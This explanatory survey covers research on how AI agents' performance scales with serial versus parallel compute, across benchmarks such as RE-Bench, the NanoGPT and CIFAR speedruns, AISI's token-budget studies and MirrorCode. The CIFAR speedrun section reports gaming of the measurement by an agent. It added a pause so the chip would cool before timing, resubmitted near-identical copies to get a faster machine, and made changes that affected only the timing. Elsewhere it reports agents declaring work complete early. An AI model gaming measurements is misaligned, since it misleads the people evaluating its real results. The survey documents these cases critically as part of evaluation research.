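Hamilton (2026) did the formal comparison with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. The gap between METR's 80% and 50% horizons is consistent with this, implying a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate.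 The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, but its estimate of the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter, and the data are not sufficient to tell which is right.

A falling failure rate might mean that agents correct themselves as they work, which would matter for the diagnostic, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It completes 55% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour ones. A single constant rate that fits the two-hour tasks would predict 9% at eight hours, so the failure rate seems to fall.

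Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Curves like METR's and Hamilton's are compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely they are measured. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Reanalyzing METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate, and found signs of a rising one for all five leading models in the older of two data releases.

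That reanalysis assumes the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, which Zhao showed can be false. Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains of simple calculations, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of the 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, the method would exaggerate any rise in the chance of failure during a task. The half-life model therefore remains a useful approximation near the 50% horizon, but success rates do not yet show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

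### Dependable execution in a research task

A researcher also has to carry out long calculations, run experiments as planned and keep track of the results, so the ability that Sinha and colleagues measured is necessary for research. They say that doing well on their task is not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But two of Ruthenis's three conditions require only a growing serial advantage achieved without human help, and a model could show that on the running sum. Only the remaining condition, that the problems be research problems of increasing complexity, rules out the running sum.

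Real research problems require both execution and judgement, and an improvement in either raises the score. Suppose a project requires a good idea, which a model has 30% of the time, followed by 693 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes the project about once in 3,500 attempts. If extra serial compute raises its accuracy to 99.9%, it succeeds 15% of the time, a more than 500-fold improvement even though its ideas are no better. Perfect execution would only double the success rate to 30%, and any further gain would have to come from trying more ideas or choosing better ones.

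## Machine-learning research tasks: agents and human experts given more time or money

Machine-learning research needs good ideas as well as dependable execution, and a computer can often score the results. Human experts have also attempted some of the same tasks as AI agents. Ruthenis never said how much faster results should grow with serial than with parallel compute, so the diagnostic lacks a standard, and the gains that experts make with extra time would be a sensible one.

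### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, in November 2024. The goal in each of its seven open-ended tasks is to make a program faster, lower a model's loss (its prediction error) or raise a win rate, according to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh on The Cognitive Revolution. One task is to speed up code that runs on a graphics chip, and another is to repair a damaged model.

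To compare the tasks, METR gave the starting solution a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. Any other result s counts as

(s − s_start) / (s_reference − s_start).

If the starting solution gets 20 points and the reference 60, a result of 50 counts as 0.75. A result better than the reference counts as more than 1.

Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The experts were allowed to use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) points out, so the human results include some help from AI.

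METR gave agents a total time budget and counted only the best score from the runs within it. It could split eight hours, for example, into four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs. To estimate this best-of-k score, METR drew many samples of k runs from those it had recorded and averaged the highest score in each sample.

| Total time per task | Result | Source of the human score | Source of the agent score |
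|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best agents scored four times as high as people | First two hours of an attempt | Best of the runs that fit into 2 hours |
| 8 hours | People were slightly ahead | One full attempt | Best of the runs that fit into 8 hours |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best agents | Best of four attempts | Best of the runs that fit into 32 hours |

The human curve is therefore serial up to eight hours and parallel after that. Between two and eight hours, it shows what one person gains by continuing to work. People scored a quarter as high as the best agents at two hours and slightly higher than them at eight, so the average human score must have risen more than fourfold. Part of that rise comes from a slow start, because a person has to read the code and set up experiments before improving anything.

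Nobody worked on a task for 32 hours. The human score at that budget is the best of four shorter attempts, so the human lead there is not evidence of persistence. If 24% of attempts reach the reference solution, and the odds are the same on every task, at least one of four attempts will reach it about 67% of the time. Keeping the best of four probably also helps people more than it helps copies of one model, because experts differ in skill and background.

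The agents' curve rose mainly because of repeated attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, on the blog joelbkr, METR staff recall expecting the curve to flatten because the tasks seemed far too hard for models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The line stayed straight as they collected more data, but the graph's horizontal axis shows the number of samples. The score from a single attempt typically levels off when plotted against the logarithm of time.

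The agents fail the diagnostic because their scores keep rising with more parallel attempts after they have stopped rising with longer runs. RE-Bench also gives best-of-k nearly ideal conditions, since an agent can usually see its score as it works and choosing the best attempt requires no judgement. A short program could run the attempts one after another and present them as a single long run, so the length of a run alone is weak evidence of autonomous research ability.

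### Newer agents and unused time

The 2024 comparison no longer describes the leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. It is hard to tell whether newer models also gain more from longer runs, partly because many agents stop before their time is up.

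PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model. According to the joelbkr post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. *1GC-7RC* (2026) sets seven research tasks for a single GPU, and GPT-5.5 used an average of 31 of its 60 minutes.

The same happens on larger projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which the agent spent less than half of its budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. In one of the projects, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach again, though 110 hours remained.

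A serial curve can therefore level off because the agent has stopped working. This affects comparisons between agents in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of scientific coding tasks with a one-hour limit. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for Fable. But Astra spent only 9.4 minutes on a task on average, so most of its runs ended long before the hour was up, and we can't tell from its flat curve how it would have done if it had kept working.

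Evidence is mixed on whether agents that do keep working benefit from longer runs. *Timely Machine* (2026) found little direct relationship between the time budget and performance on machine-learning tasks, because the first few rounds of code often decided the outcome. The models in that experiment were small, and more time clearly helped them in interactive games. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found steady gains from longer budgets for Malena, a machine-learning agent that runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper's measure, the "oracle percentile", appears to use the agent's best submission so far, selected using the true scores. Such a measure cannot fall during a run, and part of the rise may come from having more submissions to choose from.

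The largest gain is in *AutoDataBench* (2026), in which an agent writes tasks for training another model. A good task is neither too easy nor too hard for that model. The agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The extra time let it test a draft task on the other model, see how often that model succeeded, and adjust the difficulty. The agent could not have replaced these trials with more reasoning, and each adjustment depended on the previous one.

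Even so, the increase alone does not establish a serial advantage. Suppose each 45-minute attempt either succeeded or failed, with an 18.4% chance of success. At least one of four separate attempts would then succeed 56% of the time, about the same as the single long run. The real scores are more complicated, but the calculation shows why a long run should be compared with parallel attempts that use the same total time.

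An experimenter can draw a serial curve by recording the score at several points in one long run, or by starting separate runs with different time limits. METR notes in a review of capability metrics that the two methods agree only if an agent's behaviour does not depend on how much time it expects to have. Malena's behaviour does depend on this. With nearly identical prompts, its score after a given number of hours varied significantly with the total time it was told it would have. An agent that expects a long run may explore more at first, so cutting that run short would make the agent look worse than it is.

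### The apple-picking model

In RE-Bench, agents beat people over two hours but lost to them over longer periods. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest a reason by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks faster than a person but can reach only the low branches, while the person can reach the whole tree.

Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. The money spent on human and agent work is x_H and x_A, and the rates r_H and r_A set how quickly each finds the remaining apples within reach. The share of apples left on the tree is then

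λ · exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H·x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which agents and people can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. An agent working alone cannot find more than the share λ, however much it spends.

For example, suppose that an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal value and an agent can find only 40 of them. Per $1,000, the agent's rate is 1 and the human rate is 0.1. Starting from the same algorithm, they would find the following numbers of improvements on average:

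| Budget | Human alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| $2,000 | 18.1 | 34.6 |
| $4,000 | 33.0 | 39.3 |
| $10,000 | 63.2 | 40.0 |

The curves cross at just over $5,000. Doubling the agent's budget from $2,000 to $4,000 adds fewer than five improvements because the agent has already found most of those it can reach. Running a second agent for $2,000 adds the same number, even if the two combine everything they find. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human without two agents being as good as two humans.

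With these numbers, an employer would find the most improvements by spending about $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people, because beyond that point each extra dollar finds more when spent on people. A $10,000 budget split this way would yield about 71 improvements, more than either could find alone.

The model also reveals a problem with the diagnostic, because even an agent that picks at random and learns nothing from its experiments can have a large serial advantage over best-of-n, since a long run accumulates its improvements. Suppose four agents spend $500 each without communicating, and someone merges all of their improvements at the end. On average they find 34.6, exactly as many as one agent that spends $2,000, so serial work has no advantage. But if the experimenter keeps only the best of the four results, as best-of-n does, the expected number falls to about 19.

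Optimisation tasks therefore need two parallel baselines, one that keeps the best attempt and one that merges the compatible improvements from all attempts. Merging is sometimes realistic. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of the changes helped and could be combined, and together they improved the program by roughly 11%. If most of the changes were independent, several agents could have found them separately. The apple-picking agent would still fail Ruthenis's first condition, because its results stop growing at λ.

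Some real improvements become possible only after an earlier discovery, and a good researcher decides where to look next, whereas the model treats all improvements as independent. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search, but they are unsure how much this would change their conclusions. They also estimate the agents' reach only loosely, putting the value of what agents could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

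Their examples do support a difference between kinds of improvement. A human contributor to a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun developed Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two AI-assisted contributions to the same competition gained roughly 1% each by using faster library calls and combining operations on the chip.

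### What a 1% improvement costs

The NanoGPT speedrun can be used to estimate the crossing point in dollars. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Each contestant could start from the code behind the latest record.

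In July 2026, a METR team that included Cunningham and Shetty used the competition to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Because their score curves can cross more than once, METR defines the horizon as the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A and s_H are the agent's and the human's scores after spending x dollars. If the agent stays ahead at every budget, there is no finite horizon.

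To estimate the human curve, the team interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. The six records took 142 hours in total and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, the team arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which the team rounded to $2,500.

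That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One contestant reported another 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year, which the estimate leaves out. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than the average time the two contestants reported for a record. The model's estimates also agreed poorly with the contestants' own. It estimated about seven hours for a change that had taken 40 hours of reading and experiments.

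The team then ran six models, each starting from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and spend up to $10,000 on model calls and experiments. An agent had 32 H100 chips, could run many experiments at once, and could score its solutions any number of times. The software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. Each was a single long run that included a good deal of parallel work.

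All six agents seemed to make progress. But training times varied from run to run, and the agents kept whichever version had the shortest measured time, so chance could look like improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If all of them were equally fast and each measurement had a random error of 0.3%, the best one would appear about 0.9% faster than it was. When the team reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared entirely.

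The other four models made real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with a horizon of roughly $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of roughly $2,300. The lowest of the four horizons was $600. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%, so people were well ahead at the largest budget.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost of an improvement. If people could achieve each 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, while at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The agents also spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments. A better scaffold could probably have reduced that spending, but the team thought this would have little effect on the agents' largest speed-up.

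The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but the acceptable ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps in its own training logs. GPT-5.5 used a result from earlier in the run to decide what to try next, as the diagnostic requires.

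The newer models' results kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount. This is more encouraging than the flat results of single runs on RE-Bench in 2024. But the team did not compare a $10,000 run with, say, twenty separate $500 runs, so it is unclear whether the later improvements depended on the earlier ones or whether fresh attempts would have found them just as cheaply.

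### A later record, and what the extra tokens bought

In July 2026, the research organisation Fulcrum published a similar experiment with a newer model, in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. The goal was to train a network on one graphics chip, as quickly as possible, to recognise small images from the CIFAR-10 collection with 94% accuracy. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five runs of up to 100 million tokens.

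Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. Fable 5 appeared to beat it by 22.0%, but Fulcrum traced much of the gain to changes that only affected the measurement. After Fulcrum removed these and timed the solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%. The solution's main idea was to train on smaller images first and switch to full size later. This technique was common in other competitions, but nobody had used it in public attempts at the CIFAR-10 record. The other two models considered the idea but never tried it.

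Four of Fable's five runs used some form of this technique, so Fable finds it easily, and most later runs would only find it again. This fits the apple-picking model well. It also suggests that a single run was usually enough to reach the best idea found in any of the five, though five runs are too few to rule out a rarer and better one.

The second half of the best run shows that a rising serial curve can be misleading. After about 50 million tokens, Fable declared its work complete, and the software prompted it to continue. It then noticed that the first measurement in each batch was slightly faster, probably because the chip was cooler, so it added a 60-second pause before the clock started, which saved about nine milliseconds. In another run, it submitted near-identical copies of its solution about 60 times to try to get a faster machine, which is best-of-n sampling of the hardware within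 what looks like one long run.

These experiments also complicate Ruthenis's limit on human attention. Nobody steered the agents on either speedrun, but people had to do a lot of work afterwards to check which improvements were real. If longer runs produce more claims to check, the human work may grow with serial compute even when the agent works alone.

### How people's results grow with time

On NanoGPT, METR's team found that people needed about as much work to cut the record training time by 1% when it was near a minute and a half as when it was three minutes. At 16 hours for each 1%, each halving of the training time takes about 1,100 hours. This steady rate is a much more demanding standard than a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal gain takes a multiple of the work the previous one took.

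However, thirty-eight people contributed records, and each could build on what the others had published. The work was serial because later improvements used earlier ones, but no single person did all of it. The fair comparison is with a succession of agents that pass on their code and notes, or with a fleet that shares its results, rather than with one agent working alone for five days.

In the interviews, contestants described spending most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours finding a promising idea for a single record, then only a few hours tuning it. Another spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, one of which, a new way of arranging the model's attention, produced a 3.1% speed-up. Human research evidently includes a lot of trial and error, so trying many ideas does not show that an agent lacks research ability. How a person chooses which ideas to try, and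 whether failures change those choices, matters more.

AI tools are also changing the human curve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached after eight. These hours are active human time, so the experiment measures how much human attention a given result requires, which is close to Ruthenis's third condition. But a drop in the attention needed for one level of performance doesn't show how much a much longer project would need.

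No published experiment has compared serial and parallel work for both people and agents on the same tasks. Such an experiment could use RE-Bench. Some experts would work on a task for 32 hours, while others made four separate eight-hour attempts, and agents would do the same with matched budgets. The experimenters would tell everyone the time limit in advance, keep the agents from stopping early, and score the parallel attempts both by taking the best one and by merging their improvements. If one expert with 32 hours did far better than the best of four eight-hour attempts, and an agent showed a similar gap, the agent would have passed the test by the standard of human experts. If the experts showed only a small gap, the task would be unsuitable for the test, since even people who can do research would fail it.

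## Agent runs from one million to one billion tokens

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison outside machine-learning research, without human participants. It let agents use tens of millions of tokens on software, mathematics, medical and security tasks, and compared one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget. These budgets begin to approach the scale of Ruthenis's suggested comparison, in which a model completes a significantly larger share of METR's benchmark with a billion tokens than with a million. The original time-horizon study gave little sign of such an increase. According to METR's review of capability metrics, Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to level off, so the models of early 2025 would have gained little from more tokens.

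### How AISI separated the effects

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The oldest models were Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and the newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In TerminalBench, an agent does jobs through a computer's command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro it changes real software. The researchers used 12 public problems from FrontierMath. Humanity's Last Exam asks expert questions in many subjects, and HealthBench checks answers in medical conversations against doctors' checklists. The researchers also drew on AISI's earlier results for 71 short security tasks and for The Last Ones, a security exercise with 32 steps.

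On the five main benchmarks, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, counting what the model read as well as what it wrote. Whenever the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary so that the run could continue. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the software only acknowledged each answer. In the other half, it told the agent whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A separate model ended the run if it judged that the last three or more answers were equivalent.

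Only the effect of feedback required separate runs, five per task with feedback and five without. McFadyen and colleagues worked out the other effects from these same runs by noting when the first right answer appeared. A run that first succeeded after 4 million tokens counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at 10 million. They measured the effect of resubmitting by comparing the first submission with the best one. For parallel compute, they measured the coverage of ten runs, each with a tenth of the total budget.

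### What helped on each benchmark

The table gives averages over the six models, with gains in percentage points. The gains compare results at the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues allowed with results at the top of the range that other evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical and larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | One run and ten runs, same total budget |
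|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7%, 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3%, 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5%, 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7%, 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1%, 78.4% |

These gains overlap because an agent needs tokens to resubmit, so they cannot be added together. Performance on the two software benchmarks improves little with a larger budget only because evaluators already allow so many tokens on them. AISI's accompanying post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, and that the gain was about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the budget stopped at 5 million.

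HealthBench is the exception. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and using hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may simply have lacked medical knowledge, or that the scaffold or the model that graded the answers may have hidden an improvement. Resubmitting did help on HealthBench, probably because a few short answers fit within the first 16,000 tokens.

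Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and less on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, it had no significant effect on whether an agent eventually succeeded. A gain from feedback is ambiguous evidence of serial returns, because an agent that learns its answer is wrong and guesses again is doing repeated sampling inside one long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit, which looks more like repeated guessing than the development of one argument.

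Even without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, including one the agent later replaced. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their right answers.

### One long run or ten short ones

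Ten short runs did better on average than one long run on all five benchmarks at the largest token budgets, but worse at smaller ones. The ten runs overtook the long run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A short run on these last three benchmarks needs a lot of tokens to make progress. Once short runs have enough tokens, the serial advantage disappears, whereas Ruthenis's second condition requires that advantage to grow.

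However, many long runs did not use their whole budget. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath runs and 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. If a run with a budget of 10 million tokens stops after 1 million, the other 9 million go unused, while ten fresh runs can use all 10 million. The comparison therefore measures how badly these agents get stuck as well as how much they gain from building on earlier work.

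Coverage also favours parallel runs, because it assumes a perfect verifier. On HealthBench, the marking is a further problem. McFadyen and colleagues compared the marks with those of two stronger models and found that 17% of answers received at least 0.2 too much, on a scale where 0.38 counted as success. About as many received too little. They argue that these errors cancel out, which holds for an average but not when the best of ten answers counts. If the errors were independent, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one of ten answers was overmarked by that much. The errors cluster on certain questions, which reduces the effect, but the 28-point gain on HealthBench is still the least reliable in the table.

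Newer models gained less from parallel runs on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the largest budget, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Part of the trend could arise because newer models solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves less for other runs to add. That could shrink the parallel advantage to zero but not reverse it, so the reversals are the study's best evidence that newer agents make better use of a long run. The evidence is still weak, because each FrontierMath problem accounts for more than eight percentage points of the score.

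### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks, it found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens ≈ c · tᵃ,

where t is the human time, c is a constant, and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. Because the pattern holds for the cheapest successes, agents wasting tokens cannot fully explain it.

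Individual tasks vary widely around this line. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. These round figures rise faster than the fitted law. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with a = 1 it should take only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A week's work would then reach a billion tokens only if the one-minute task used more than 400,000.

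An agent that adds up lists of numbers can illustrate an awkward consequence of the law for the diagnostic. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake and uses ten tokens per number. A benchmark is split equally among lists of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million numbers.

| Token budget per list | Longest list the agent can finish | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 numbers | 25% |
| 1 million | 100,000 numbers | 50% |
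| 10 million | 1 million numbers | 75% |
| 100 million | 10 million numbers | 100% |

On a logarithmic axis, the score rises in a straight line, by 25 points for every tenfold increase in budget. The agent's ability stays the same throughout, and a larger budget only lets it finish longer lists. Serial compute also has a very large advantage over parallel compute, because a hundred separate runs of 1 million tokens will never finish the longest list. A real benchmark with tasks of many lengths will have a rising curve for the same reason, whether or not its agents can do research.

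*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same distinction about costs, separating using more compute on a task of a given size from using more because the task is larger. Models use more compute than they used to partly because they take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

### The curve for a single task

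In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues analyzed two sets of agent tasks one task at a time. Average success across tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the serial token budget. On an individual task, though, successful runs tended to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success followed an S-shaped curve over a narrow range of budgets. The researchers argue that this narrow range distinguishes serial from parallel scaling.

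With repeated sampling on a single task, raising coverage from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. If the task instead has ten stages that one agent must complete in order, each taking a random time with the same average, the same rise takes only 2.3 times as many tokens. A narrow range is therefore a sign that the agent's work accumulates over the run, but not a sign of judgement. The agent that adds numbers would have the narrowest possible range, because it would always finish a given list after the same number of tokens.

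Estimating a curve for a single task also takes less compute than running a full benchmark. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation required five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is the subject of Ruthenis's first condition.

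### Time horizons at larger budgets

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it also lowers a model's measured time horizon. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its security tasks at several budgets. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The Last Ones would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

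Under the power law, a 20-fold increase in tokens would lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold if tokens were the only obstacle at both budgets. The horizon lengthened about sevenfold, which suggests that the longer tasks were also harder in some way that more tokens did not overcome. The comparison is rough, because the law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success 80% of the time.

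The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute, although they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

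The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found a less clear pattern. In its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance eventually levels off for models from every period. The number of tokens that models can use productively has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Results from McFadyen and colleagues help reconcile this with AISI's conclusion. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens was clearly larger for newer models on the short security tasks, and tended to be larger on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. It hardly changed on the other three benchmarks where they measured it. For the condition that growth should have no ceiling, the point where a curve levels off matters more than its slope, and MIRI and AISI broadly agree that newer models can use more tokens before levelling off.

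### Reporting a curve instead of a score

If performance is still rising when an evaluation ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Readers often cannot tell whether performance was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used, and 42 gave no token limit. They recommend that evaluators report results over a wide range of budgets, describe the rules for submissions and feedback, and compare models at the same budget.

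METR agrees that a single score is enough when the curve levels off early. When the curve keeps rising, METR suggests also reporting how quickly it rises, for example as the points gained from each tenfold increase in spending. A low token limit can still be useful for comparing strong models. METR quotes an AISI evaluation in which models succeeded so often without a 2.5-million-token limit that their time horizons couldn't be calculated.

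As the agent that adds numbers shows, a curve for the whole benchmark is not enough for the diagnostic, which should also include curves for individual tasks and for parallel runs. McFadyen and colleagues separate reach (which tasks a model can solve at least twice in repeated runs) from reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). Newer models improved in reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and in reliability on five, but their gains in efficiency were uneven. Greater reach is closest to what Ruthenis wanted to see, because a model that only becomes more reliable is still solving the same problems.

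### MirrorCode and the billion-token run

The largest budgets so far come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent gets a working program, its documentation and some example tests, and has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. It can run the original any number of times but cannot see the original's source code or use the internet. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the answers to the visible ones.

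One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI thinks an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to recreate it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect, though it doesn't meet the strict definition of a solution. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not.

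When Epoch AI released its results in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Some of the success may come from memory, because the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and doubts that memory explains most of the results, since models recreated some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember.

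Agents do not always use such large budgets. SWE-Marathon consists of 20 projects, such as writing a compiler or a complete application. ZenML (2026) reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code, completed 26% of them. Attempts used 31 million tokens on average, and the longest used 877 million.

An agent run of a billion tokens also contains much less than a billion tokens of thought. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models used on a single-round reasoning task, mainly because an agent rereads its context at every step. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step. A billion tokens then covers about 10,000 steps, and the agent writes 5 million tokens. Kokotajlo's hypothetical billion-token model, by contrast, wrote all billion tokens in its chain of thought.

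### A billion tokens against a million

On tasks of this length, the increase that Ruthenis described is almost certain. At roughly ten tokens per line, writing 16,000 lines of code once takes 160,000 tokens. A budget of a million would leave very little for reading the documentation, running the original program and fixing mistakes. Any model that can recreate gotree with a large budget will therefore complete far more of such a benchmark with a billion tokens than with a million. Early 2025 models could not do the work at any budget, so this is real progress, but it could come from either careful execution or strategic thinking.

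Runs at these budgets still lack a parallel baseline. Since each parallel run needs enough tokens to finish, a fair test would compare one run of a billion tokens with ten runs of 100 million, on programs that an agent can sometimes complete with 100 million. AISI's comparison stopped at a total of 30 million tokens. Epoch AI's leaderboard already includes three attempts at each task, each with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI could cut those attempts off at a third of a given budget and check whether the best of the three matches one run that uses the full budget.

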